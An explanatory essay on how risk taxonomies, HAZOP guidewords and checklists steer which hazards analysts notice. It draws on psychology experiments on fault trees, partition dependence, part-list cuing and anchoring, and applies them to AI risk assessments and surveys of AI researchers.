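# How risk taxonomies, guidewords and checklists affect which AI hazards analysts notice

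## Hazard analysis and the lists that guide it

Hazard analysis is an organised search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers usually do it before the system goes into use, while the design is still easy to change, and several of the best-known methods come from the chemical industry. People who study the harms of AI systems have borrowed some of those methods, and they also work from published catalogues of AI risks. Either way, they usually start from a list, which can remind them of a hazard they would have forgotten or draw their attention away from one they would otherwise have seen.

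*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), a taxonomy of harms from AI speech generators, defines a harm as a negative outcome that brings loss of value or damage to people, a hazard as a source or situation with the potential for harm, and a risk as the likelihood and severity of that harm. A tool that can synthesise a convincing voice is therefore a hazard. The harm occurs when someone uses it to phone in a false threat and armed police burst into a house. The risk is how likely that is and how bad it would be.

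Engineers do not all use these words this way. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004), a hazard is an inherent property with the energy to do damage, such as the toxicity of chlorine. A worked example in the *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) from the Department of Planning in New South Wales, Australia, uses "hazard" to mean a departure from the design that could cause damage. If two studies each report forty hazards, their analysts may therefore have counted different things.

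The output of a hazard analysis is mostly a table of scenarios. In one scenario, a cooling pump fails (the cause), a chemical reaction runs too hot (the deviation from normal operation) and a vessel bursts (the consequence). Analysts add the existing safeguards to the table and decide whether further action is needed.

### Three kinds of list

Analysts can't reliably remember everything that can go wrong, and a list lets a team draw on other people's experience. It also lets newcomers contribute. For example, the U.S. Department of Energy allows less experienced engineers to apply a checklist once experienced engineers have written it. Any entry in such a list that directs an analyst's attention is a cue, and cues serve different purposes in different lists.

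A risk taxonomy sorts harms or their causes into categories. Hutiri and colleagues review one for generative AI with six areas, including misinformation, malicious use, and harms to human autonomy. An analyst can use the headings as places to look, but can't learn from them how a harm comes about. Hutiri and colleagues likewise object that the taxonomies they reviewed classify harms without modelling who suffers them and who is responsible. They add that filing impersonation under fraud misplaces cases in which someone clones a voice for trolling or to sway an election.

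With a guideword set, the analyst instead takes a short word such as "no" or "late", joins it to a part or property of the design, and imagines the resulting deviation, even if nobody has seen that failure before.

An analyst uses a checklist to confirm specific points, such as whether the pressure relief valves have had their scheduled inspection. Each answer is yes, no, not applicable, or needs more information. Checklists suit known problems in familiar equipment, but an analyst can answer yes to every question and still miss a hazard that none of them covers. In practice, taxonomies, guidewords and checklists overlap, since analysts turn taxonomy headings into checklists and use checklists to start discussions.

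### HAZOP on a hydrogen fluoride line

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, is the method that relies most on guidewords. Rausand (2005) traces it to the British chemical company ICI in 1963, and Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, describes it as the most commonly used method of its kind in the world. A team of about five to eight people, including designers and operators, divides the plant into nodes, typically a length of pipe or a vessel. For each node, they state the design intent (what should happen there). They then combine guidewords with parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature to identify possible deviations from that intent. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it, what would follow, and whether existing safeguards are enough.

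The U.S. Department of Energy works through a system that feeds hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and potentially deadly chemical, to a reactor. The node is the supply line to the vaporizer. The intent is that nitrogen pressure pushes liquid hydrogen fluoride out of a cylinder and along the line, hot water vaporizes it, and the gas goes on to the reactor. Applied to flow, the guidewords give this:

| Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Decision |
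|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No flow | Supply valve closed, or vaporizer inlet plugged or frozen | Reactor process loses its supply; effects unknown | Find out the effects and what protection exists |
| No | No flow | Line ruptures | Toxic release, possible deaths | None: unlikely, and the pipe has protection against impact |
| Less | Low flow | Supply valve partly closed, or inlet partly plugged | Liquid flashes to gas, relief valve opens, release to the stack or the storage area | Consider ways to keep the vent valve closed in operation |
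| More | High flow | None identified | – | – |
| Reverse | Backflow | None identified | – | – |
| Other than | Wrong material | Cylinder holds something else | Unknown | Investigate |

The last row, "other than", does not appear in the handbook's partial HAZOP worksheet, which stops at "reverse". "Other than" means that something quite different happens instead of what was intended. Hydro Tasmania (2026), an Australian power company, pairs it with misdirected flow, and the U.S. Department of Energy gives transfer from the wrong source as an example. On this line, a wrong source would be a cylinder of some other chemical, which the handbook covers in a separate "what if" analysis of the same system. In the handbook's other worked example, a chlorination system, the supplier once made this kind of mistake and sent a cylinder of phosgene, so staff test each delivery. At the hydrogen fluoride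 dock, the checklist records no check on deliveries because that supplier had never caused trouble.

Once the team has finished with flow it moves on to the next parameter, then to the next node.

### FMEA, STPA and SWIFT

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each component can fail and what happens to the system if it does. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak. For each failure mode, the team records the worst effect, how anyone would detect the failure, what would compensate for it, and a severity class. Because the analysis starts from components, it searches thoroughly for individual component failures. The NSW Department of Planning considers the method good at finding important single failures but ineffective at finding combinations of failures, and notes that analysts do not usually treat human operators separately.

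In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts look for control actions that would be unsafe even if every component works as designed. They first name the losses they want to prevent, then draw the control structure (who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back), examine each command, and build scenarios that explain how it could go wrong. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways a command can be unsafe: a controller fails to give a command that safety requires; it gives an unsafe one; it gives a safe one too early or too late; or the action stops too soon or goes on too long. The list guides the search because an analyst who just looks at the diagram and thinks up scenarios may take a lopsided view and leave large gaps, as 向山 (2025) argues in a Japanese note on the method. Building scenarios, the last step, has had less structure.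 Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to do it, partly so that analysts can review the scenarios for completeness.

The structured what-if technique, SWIFT, is looser and quicker. A team asks "what if?" about a whole system or subsystem, one category at a time, such as operating errors, loss of power or water, and emergencies. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* guidance uses the example of a ship-to-ship fuel transfer, where one question is what happens if an operator connects the hose to the wrong tank. It says the team should think freely about each category before turning to the checklist, so that the checklist does not become a "cheat sheet" that stifles creativity. The guidance is not quite consistent on this, because it tells leaders to keep checklists out of the experts' hands during brainstorming but also to circulate the checklist to the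 whole team before the first session.

### What it means for a list to steer

That advice on order assumes that a list can change what people think of. Steering is the difference between what analysts find with a given list and what the same analysts would have found without it, or with another. A finished analysis cannot reveal steering because it does not show what the analysts would have found otherwise. A list can help analysts notice some hazards and make them miss others. Suppose a team finds twenty hazards with a list and would have found twenty without it, but only twelve are the same. The total is unchanged, but the list has added eight hazards and made the team miss eight others. The missed hazards are the list's blind spots if the team could have recognised them and teams using the list tend to miss them.

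The U.S. Department of Energy's hydrogen fluoride example shows how a checklist can add hazards that a team missed. After a what-if round with eight questions, the checklist adds two potentially fatal scenarios: a relief valve that fails closed, and an operator who disconnects an empty cylinder without first shutting its valve. But this is a teaching example, with no second team that spent the same extra time thinking without the checklist. It also can't show which hazards the team might have missed if it had started with the checklist, because a team can't brainstorm as if it had never seen the list.

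Hazard lists can steer analysts in four main ways, the plainest of which is omission. Checklists, in the U.S. Department of Energy's words, are "limited by their authors' experience", and some hazards are too unusual to be in the standard ones. Guidewords are more general, and Primatech holds that a standard guideword and a suitable parameter can generate any conceivable deviation. Hazards can still be missed through the choice of parameters, which teams often pick from a ready-made list without working out the design intent. They can also be missed because of gaps in the drawing. According to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), the international HAZOP standard acknowledges that a study can consider only the parts that appear on the design representation.

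Analysts can still find a hazard when the most relevant guideword is missing, because another guideword may lead them to it. The guidewords in the NSW Department of Planning's refinery example include high pressure but not low pressure. A distillation column that cools after shutdown can suck in air, which might form an explosive mixture, and the team in the example identifies this hazard through "reverse flow".

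How a list divides a system also affects which hazards analysts notice. A HAZOP team may miss deviations if a node covers too much of the plant, while nodes that are too small slow the work and separate causes from their consequences. The hydrogen fluoride worksheet lists no cause for backflow in the supply line, but the what-if analysis, which treats the system as a whole, includes the possibility that a loss of nitrogen pressure lets hydrogen fluoride contaminate the nitrogen supply. Primatech expects different divisions of a plant to give equivalent results but concedes that nobody has proved this empirically.

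Most lists have a catch-all category meant to cover whatever the named entries leave out. SWIFT has "process upsets of unspecified origin". In the NSW Department of Planning's table, "other than" covers start-up, shutdown, catalyst changes and corrosion. How a list divides hazards can affect how likely analysts judge them to be, as well as which ones they find. People may give a danger more weight when it has its own heading than when it falls under a catch-all, an effect psychologists call partition dependence.

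Examples are a third way that lists affect what analysts notice. Hydro Tasmania's guideword sheet gives five typical causes of excess flow, such as a control valve that fails open, but leaves the entry for misdirected flow blank. A tired team could easily copy the five causes and skip the blank entry. Fixation is the tendency to stick to examples already seen. Anchoring is the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate towards it.

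Finally, analysts use a list to decide when to stop. Under the NSW Department of Planning's procedure, once the team has covered every guideword, it highlights the whole pipe on the drawing to mark it complete. The U.S. Department of Energy suggests that a team may document a completed checklist to "help illustrate the completeness of the analysis". But a fully ticked list shows only that the team reached the end of it. Some methods therefore add a simple final check. A SWIFT leader closes by asking whether "anything else" comes to mind, and the 2016 edition of the HAZOP standard suggests a final "common sense check", though with another checklist. Without any list, reviewers have no structure to audit against, which the UK Ministry of Defence counts among the disadvantages of what-if analysis.

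### Why more findings need not mean a better analysis

The number of hazards a team records is a misleading measure of how much it noticed. One hazard can appear under several cues. Primatech shows that "as well as flow" and "other than flow" can both lead to the same unwanted chemical reaction. Many entries are trivial. In the refinery example, low flow in the feed line is "not a problem", and the row for zero flow repeats this. Both rows are there for illustration, and a team that recorded only important findings would leave them out, so its list would be shorter even though it had noticed just as much. Other entries are false, because the team has imagined a path that the real system cannot follow.

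The method can also determine how many possible deviations an analyst considers. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) examines a robotic walker that helps frail patients stand up. That task has nine conditions, and six guidewords apply to each, so the analyst has 54 possible deviations to consider before knowing whether any is dangerous, and a seventh guideword would raise the total to 63.

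Experts can remove duplicates and bad entries from a list of hazards, but they cannot measure how complete it is. Completeness is the number of real hazards found divided by the number that exist, and nobody knows how many exist. Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard.

Evaluators often pool the hazards that several teams found and treat the pool as the full set. If two teams each find thirty valid hazards, with twenty in common, the pool holds forty and each team scores 75 per cent. But if eighty hazards exist, each team has found 37.5 per cent of them.

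Analysts can try to estimate how many hazards two teams both missed from the overlap in their findings, as biologists estimate a fish population by catching, marking and catching again. If each team finds 30 hazards and 20 of them are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 20 = 45. The teams found 40 between them, so about five are missing. But the calculation assumes that the teams search independently, and teams given the same list tend to find and miss the same hazards. If the overlap rises to 27, the estimate falls to about 33, which is also the number the teams found between them, so it looks as if nothing is missing.

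Researchers can instead plant known hazards in a test case and measure what share of them analysts find, but this covers only the hazards the researchers thought to plant. Or they can wait for accidents, which reveal only the hazards that have already caused harm and been reported. Trials that compare hazard analysis methods have to rely on imperfect measures like these.

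## Experiments on incomplete and subdivided lists

Psychologists can give comparable groups of people different versions of the same list and compare their answers, which a working team can't do. The best-known experiments of this kind used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the things that can go wrong with a system. Engineers draw fault trees for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein drew one for a car that will not start.

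### The car that would not start

The tree had seven main branches: insufficient battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, mischievous acts or vandalism, and all other problems. Each branch was divided into more specific causes. One group of experienced mechanics saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cases in which a car won't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

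Removing branches from the diagram does not change how often cars fail, so the second group should have moved every case from the missing branches into "all other problems". If mechanics with the full tree gave 40 cases to those three branches and 5 to the catch-all, for example, mechanics with the shorter tree should give the catch-all 45. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book written for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) reports that the mechanics raised it only half as much as they should have. In this hypothetical case, they would give the catch-all 25 cases and assign the other 20 to the branches still shown, making those causes look more common than they are. The missing branches distorted college students' estimates much more than mechanics' estimates.

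The mechanics knew that cars have starters and ignition systems, and they had a catch-all category for faults the list omitted, but they still assigned far too few cases to it. This is evidence against relying on an "other" heading to make up for what a risk taxonomy leaves out. However, the experiment measured how many cases people assigned to the catch-all, not whether they could name what belonged there. A mechanic might have thought of a failed ignition coil immediately and still given such faults too few cases.

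Heuer expects people to do worse on intelligence problems, where missing information is harder to recognise than in a tidy diagram of a familiar machine. The same presumably applies to a new AI product. This is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because nobody knows how a new AI product can fail as well as a mechanic knows how a car can.

Fischhoff and colleagues also changed the tree without removing anything. Adding detail had only a small effect on people's estimates, but people judged the same faults more important when the tree showed them as two branches instead of one. So a hazard may gain more weight from becoming a main heading than from a longer description under an existing one.

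### Why the catch-all stays too small

Heuer describes the effect of gaps in the evidence as "out of sight, out of mind". Psychologists call this availability: people judge a thing likely when examples of it come easily to mind, and they are less likely to think of examples from a missing branch. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found the same bias in managers and reduced it by asking them to generate further causes. If people raise their estimate for the catch-all category after thinking of more causes, then part of the original underestimate came from not having thought of them. But this isn't a clean test of availability, because asking for more causes also hints that there are more to find.

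The shortfall has at least two other possible explanations, ambiguity and credibility, which Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate from availability in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. With the ignition branch gone, a mechanic could reasonably count a bad spark plug under "other engine problems". Those cases would then go to a named branch instead of the catch-all, even though nobody had forgotten them. People may also assume that whoever drew the tree knew the subject and included everything important. If they have been given no reason to distrust the list, it is sensible for them to infer that "all other" is small. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and separately watched people generate causes of the fault to isolate availability.

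These explanations have different consequences for a hazard analysis. If availability is the cause, the team may never notice the hazard. If ambiguity is the cause, the team notices the hazard but files it under another category, much as the refinery team in the New South Wales guidelines identified a low-pressure hazard under "reverse flow", and only a tally by category would be wrong. If people are relying on the list's credibility, they are likely to defer more to a list from a standards body than to one a colleague has just drafted, and a plain warning that the list is incomplete should help.

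Expertise also helped in an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but even they did not fully adjust for the omitted categories. This fits the gap between the mechanics and the students.

### Support theory

Removing a branch and splitting a branch look like different manipulations, but one theory covers both. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

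P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Support tends to grow when someone unpacks a description by spelling out what it includes, so judged probabilities can change even when nobody has learned anything new about the car. Suppose "an electrical fault" has a support of 30 and "anything else" has 70. The judged probability of an electrical fault is then 30 per cent. If unpacking it into "a flat battery, a faulty starter or a faulty ignition" raises its support to 50, the judged probability becomes 50 / 120, or about 42 per cent. If someone unpacks "anything else" instead, and its support rises to 100, the judged probability of an electrical fault falls to 30 / 130, or about 23 per cent.

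A catch-all is the extreme case of a packed description. It covers many things without naming any of them, so people give it less support than they would give its contents if they saw them listed.

Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions. When there are just two possibilities, people's probabilities add up to 100 per cent. With more than two, the separate judgements add up to more than 100, a pattern called subadditivity. To see how the formula produces this pattern, suppose three causes each have a support of 30 when named. Each gets 30 / 90, or a third, when judged against the other two by name. But if the person compares each cause with "anything else", and the other two have a support of only 45 when lumped together, each gets 30 / 75, or 40 per cent, and the three judgements total 120 per cent.

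The mechanics were dividing a fixed 100 cases, so their estimates could not total more than 100, and the distortion appeared in the catch-all category. A team that rates each hazard separately has no such limit. If its members are asked how likely each hazard is to cause the next incident, they may overrate every hazard on the list, and nobody will notice unless someone adds up the estimates. Subadditivity is also stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. Estimating cases out of 100 is a frequency judgement, so the car experiment may have used the format that produces less subadditivity.

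### Partition dependence

Support theory attributes the effects of a list to what it reminds people of or fails to remind them of. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argued that the way a list divides the possibilities also affects judgements, even apart from these reminders. They suggest that people start by giving each of the n categories on a list the same probability, 1/n, which they call an ignorance prior, then adjust too little for what they know about the differences between categories. This resembles anchoring, except that the anchor comes from the number of categories rather than from a number someone has shown the person.

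Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found this partition dependence both for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. It was weaker in people who knew the subject better, but it persisted even among leading experts in decision analysis, a field whose members draw up lists of possibilities for other people to judge. Fox and Clemen concluded that earlier explanations of the fault tree results, including availability and ambiguity, could not fully account for partition dependence.

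Forgetting can't be the full explanation, because the wording of a question can change people's probability estimates even when they know all the possibilities. Asking for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. Asking for the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven. The event is the same, yet the first wording pulls answers towards 1/2 and the second towards 1/7.

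Fox and Rottenstreich published experiments with questions like this in 2003, using small groups. When the wording suggested a comparison among all n possibilities, 49 per cent of the answers were exactly 1/n, compared with 19 per cent when it suggested only two possibilities. The effect also appeared when people had some evidence to consider. After reading part of a letter of recommendation for a job candidate, one group gave a median estimate of 40 per cent for the candidate's chance of success. The median was 23 per cent in the group whose question called to mind the whole field of candidates.

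In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of these tests with 603 Americans recruited online, after registering their methods and criteria. They replicated most of the findings, but with weaker effects. One judgement question and the only test involving a decision gave no consistent support. In the original version of the decision test, 23 per cent of people chose a riskier option when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 11 per cent when it suggested many. The way a list divides things therefore seems to affect the numbers people give more reliably than the choices they make, although a single decision task is weak evidence either way. This matters to hazard analysts because they usually rate risks in order to decide what to fix.

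Partition dependence may also explain the car experiment. Someone who knew nothing about cars might divide the 100 cases equally among the branches shown. With the full tree, each of the seven branches would get about 14 cases. With three branches removed, each of the remaining four would get 25, so "all other problems" would rise from 14 to 25. But that branch now has to cover what four branches covered before, to which the same person gave 4/7 of the cases, or about 57. The increase is therefore a quarter of what it should be. The mechanics' increase was about half of what it should have been, as one would expect from people who start near equal shares and then use some of what they know.

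Adding detail beneath a branch leaves the number of branches unchanged. If people start by giving each main branch an equal share, extra detail should have little effect, and Fischhoff and colleagues did find only small effects. Under support theory, the effects should be larger, because adding detail is a form of unpacking.

### The same AI risks under four headings and under seven

The pull towards equal shares is easy to put into numbers. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a paper on how to reduce partition dependence, starts from a model in which a judged probability is a linear mix of two things: the support for the event, and a term for the prior belief that all the categories are equally likely. In a simple version,

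judged probability = (1 − w) × own view + w × 1/n

where w is the weight of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (the person just divides equally).

In a hypothetical example, a company is about to release an AI customer-service assistant and asks its assessor what will cause the first serious incident. Without a form, she would give wrong answers a 50 per cent chance, deliberate misuse 20, leaks of private data 20 and something else 10. Her form might have those four headings, or it might have seven because its designer split deliberate misuse into fraud, harassment, disinformation and hacking. She thinks each of those is equally likely, at 5 per cent. The figures are invented, and w is set at 0.5 to make the effect easy to see.

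| Cause of the first serious incident | Her own view | Form with four headings | Form with seven headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50% | 37.5% | 32.1% |
| Deliberate misuse | 20% | 22.5% | 38.6% (four headings at 9.6% each) |
| Leaks of private data | 20% | 22.5% | 17.1% |
| All other problems | 10% | 17.5% | 12.1% |

On the form with four headings, each estimate is pulled towards 25 per cent, so misuse gets half of 20 plus half of 25, which is 22.5 per cent. On the longer form, each estimate is pulled towards 1/7, or 14.3 per cent, but misuse has four headings, so its total rises to 38.6 per cent. It overtakes wrong answers as the company's main worry, although the assessor's beliefs have not changed. With these beliefs, the order changes only when w is above about 0.41. At lower values, misuse still gains, but wrong answers stay first.

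Unlike the catch-all on the car tree, this one comes out too large on both forms, because the assessor thinks that little belongs in it and equal shares give it more than that. A catch-all comes out too small when a lot belongs in it, as when somebody has left important categories off the list, which is when people most need it to work.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a theory of how people form probability judgements, explains the size of w by treating the equal shares as a prior that a person's mental samples gradually outweigh. Roughly, it is as if the person recalled some past incidents, added one imaginary incident to each heading and then worked out the proportions. If she recalls ten incidents, two of them misuse, she estimates the share of misuse at 3/14, or 21 per cent, with four headings. With seven headings, four of them for misuse, she estimates it at 6/17, or 35 per cent.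 If she can recall 100 incidents, 20 of them misuse, her estimates are 20.2 and 22.4 per cent, and the layout hardly matters. This agrees with Fox and Clemen's finding that knowledge weakens the effect. It also suggests that the layout of a list will matter most for new kinds of system, which have few past incidents to recall.

People divide other things in a similar way. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* describes allocations of money as a compromise between what people prefer and a general tendency towards equal shares. In one study it discusses, graduate students divided hypothetical financial aid among income brackets. Some saw five brackets below $75,000 and one above, and others saw the reverse. Ding and Feldman mention a study in which people chose job applicants who varied more on whichever attribute, such as nationality or university, the experimenters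 had used to group them. Experienced human resources staff did the same. However, one team repeated an experiment in which people chose sweets from several bowls and found no sign of the effect, although Feldman and another colleague did replicate it.

If the tendency extends to working time, it could affect which hazards a team finds as well as how it rates them. Suppose a team has seven hours to look for hazards in the customer-service assistant. If it divides the time equally among four headings, misuse gets an hour and three quarters. If misuse is split into four headings, making seven in total, it gets four hours and the other three headings get an hour each. The team would then probably find more kinds of misuse and fewer kinds of wrong answer. None of these experiments tested this, however. They measured probabilities, choices and sums of money, and a person can misjudge how likely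 a hazard is without having overlooked it.

### Headings help memory, and examples can hurt it

Memory experiments measure something closer to noticing, because they count what people think of. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and try to recall them a little later, some with hints. Two kinds of hint have opposite effects on recall, and hazard lists contain both.

If the words fall into groups such as fruits and tools, people recall more of them when they see the names of the groups, as Tulving and Pearlstone showed in the 1960s. But people who are given some of the words as hints often recall fewer of the remaining words than people who get no hints. Slamecka first reported this effect, which is called part-list cuing. It has proved very robust over five decades and in a variety of settings, according to *Self-paced part-list cuing*, although researchers initially dismissed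 it as an artefact of the procedure.

In a hazard list, a bare heading such as "loss of privacy" should therefore help an analyst remember privacy hazards. An entry under it, such as "the assistant reads out another customer's address", could make the other privacy hazards harder to remember. Many lists include both, so their net effect could be to help or hinder recall. If part-list cuing also occurs with hazard lists, an engineer who knows a sixth cause of excess flow would be more likely to think of it when given only the guideword than when given Hydro Tasmania's sheet, which lists five typical causes.

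*Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory* sets out psychologists' three main explanations for the harm. In blocking, the examples on the page keep coming to mind and get in the way of recalling the others. In inhibition, going over the examples makes the remaining items less active in memory. In strategy disruption, the examples impose a different order from the one people would use to work through what they know. An operator who remembers a plant by walking through it in her head, from the loading dock to the reactor, loses her place if the sheet starts with the reactor.

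The two explanations have different practical consequences. If a list merely disrupts the operator's order, she can put it away and start her walk again. But if it has made some memories less active, putting it away may not bring them back at once. The UK Ministry of Defence advises thinking freely about each category before opening the SWIFT checklist, which would avoid both problems on the first pass, whether or not that was the intention.

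Examples can also improve recall. Lehmer and Bäuml (2018), in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, review the conditions in which this happens and explain the mixed results by harmful mechanisms and a helpful one that work against each other. The helpful mechanism is context reactivation, in which an example reminds a person of the situation where they learned the other items and so helps them recall those items. An engineer who last worked on a similar plant years ago might therefore benefit from reading about one accident there, while a colleague who left the same plant yesterday might do better without it. This prediction is a guess based on the mechanism, and it would be fairly easy to test.

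Finding hazards differs from recalling words in two ways. Analysts draw on general knowledge built up over years, whereas every right answer in the standard experiment is something the person saw shortly before. Analysts must also sometimes imagine a failure that has never happened. *Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory* reports that researchers have found both the harm and the benefit in general knowledge as well as in memory for particular events, so the first difference may not matter much. The second is more serious, because a hint that makes old hazards harder to remember might still make new ones easier to imagine, and recall experiments cannot detect that.

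Lehmer and Bäuml also connect part-list cuing with collaborative inhibition, the finding that people who recall a list together tend to produce fewer items than the same number of people who work alone and then pool their answers. One person's suggestions may act on the others as a partial list does. Most HAZOP and SWIFT sessions are group discussions, so their members would then cue one another even without a list. A trial that compares a team using a list with a team using none would be comparing two sets of cues, because the second team would still be cued by its members' suggestions.

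## Anchoring in expert elicitation and AI risk surveys

People who work together also hear one another's estimates. If the first person to speak puts the chance of a data leak at 30 per cent, anchoring may draw the others' estimates towards 30. If that person also describes a leak, fixation may keep the others thinking about leaks. The classic experiment on anchoring used a wheel of fortune, and those on fixation used pictures of flawed designs.

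### A wheel of fortune and a spill-proof cup

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) had people watch a wheel stop at 10 for one group and 65 for another. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that saw 10 and 45 per cent in the group that saw 65. Although the wheel's number was irrelevant to the question, the medians differed by 20 points, a little over a third of the 55-point gap between the starting numbers.

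People can fixate on an example even when it contains no number. In experiments that Jansson and Smith published in 1991, student designers worked alone on problems such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Half saw a picture of an existing solution, and half saw only the problem. The pictured designs had deliberate faults, some of which contradicted the brief. Students who had seen a picture tended to repeat its features, including the faults, even when they were told to avoid those features. *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, a later paper on the same effect, notes that the result held for four design problems.

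A hazard form can influence both an analyst's estimates and which hazards they list. If the likelihood column offers "1 in 10,000" as a sample entry, the number may anchor the analyst's own estimate. If the first row describes an assistant that reads out a customer's address, the analyst may list more ways of leaking an address. Deleting the sample number would not prevent the second effect.

People fixate on their own ideas as well as on examples they are shown. In the University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas*, about 120 students designed a cup or a bicycle rack. Half saw an example and half produced a first design of their own, and then everyone brainstormed for 30 minutes. The students without an example stayed closer to their own first idea than the others did to the example. The comparison is a little unfair, since one person's ideas would resemble one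 another anyway, but it is still a reason not to assume that analysts who start without a list are free of anchoring.

Warnings about fixation help only sometimes. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave three of Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that first learned about fixation and its effects copied fewer features than the control teams. The sample was small, however, and Jansson and Smith's own instructions to avoid particular features had failed. Explaining fixation may help more than forbidding particular features, but that is a guess.

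### How Delphi, SHELF and IDEA work

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for drawing judgements from experts, and widely used protocols include Delphi, SHELF and IDEA. Suppose a company wants to know how likely its new customer-service assistant is to leak private data in its first year, and three experts privately estimate 2, 10 and 30 per cent.

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median and range, often with the reasons people gave. The experts answer again, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. Anonymity keeps experts from deferring to the most senior person's number, but the summary can still anchor their next estimates. If the median is 10 per cent and an expert lowers her estimate from 30 to 15 per cent, she may have learned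 something from the reasons or may just have drifted towards the median. Her new answer would look the same in either case.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, deals mainly with uncertain quantities, such as how many customers a leak would affect. A facilitator first gives the experts a summary of the evidence. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, followed by a middle value and the points that divide the range into four equally probable parts. The experts set the range first because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it and make the range too narrow. The facilitator shows everyone the estimates, and the group discusses why they differ. Finally, the experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion.

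IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts look into the question and privately give a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess. They then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them, mainly to share evidence and clear up different readings of the question. Afterwards they estimate again in private, and the organiser averages the second answers. The experts do not have to agree, so one who still estimates 30 per cent after the discussion keeps her full weight in the average.

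These steps protect better against anchoring than against fixation. Having experts answer privately first stops one expert's example from reaching the others too early, but they have all read the same question and briefing, and often the same list. The original Delphi method opens with a round in which experts name the issues themselves, which should help, but many organisers skip that round and start from a ready-made list.

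*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) started from such a list. It recruited 272 experts for a three-round Delphi study, and 214 of them finished. They rated 24 categories of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. For each category, the experts estimated how likely different severities of harm were over five years, under two scenarios. Such ratings can show which of the 24 categories experts consider worst, but not whether they would have rated an unlisted category worse than all of them.

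Researchers could test whether a protocol reduces anchoring by showing some experts a high, irrelevant number and others a low one, then checking whether the gap between the groups' estimates shrinks from round to round. Accuracy is not a good measure of this, because averaging several people's answers cancels some of their errors even if a number has biased all of them.

A forecasting tournament gives some indirect evidence, although it used none of these three protocols. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with unusually accurate records, spent four months explaining and discussing their forecasts of threats to humanity. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's forecasts much. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would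 cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Other people's estimates evidently had little influence, but the participants may have been anchored on their own first estimates, much as the Michigan students stuck to their own first designs.

### The extinction question in several wordings

Surveys of AI researchers have larger samples, and one randomly assigned respondents to different question wordings. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for the research group AI Impacts in October 2023. They gave each researcher one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of AI that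 outperforms people at every task.

| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Effect of such AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

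The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet its median is twice as high, as it was in the 2022 survey. Support theory predicts this kind of result, because a named cause brings more to mind than a general description. Some researchers may also have read the second question as asking what would happen if humans did lose control.

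The doubling of the median from 5 to 10 per cent makes the effect look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumped even though the share who gave 10 per cent or more rose only from 47 to 51 per cent. The means differ by 3.2 points, which chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred, so the effect is probably real but modest.

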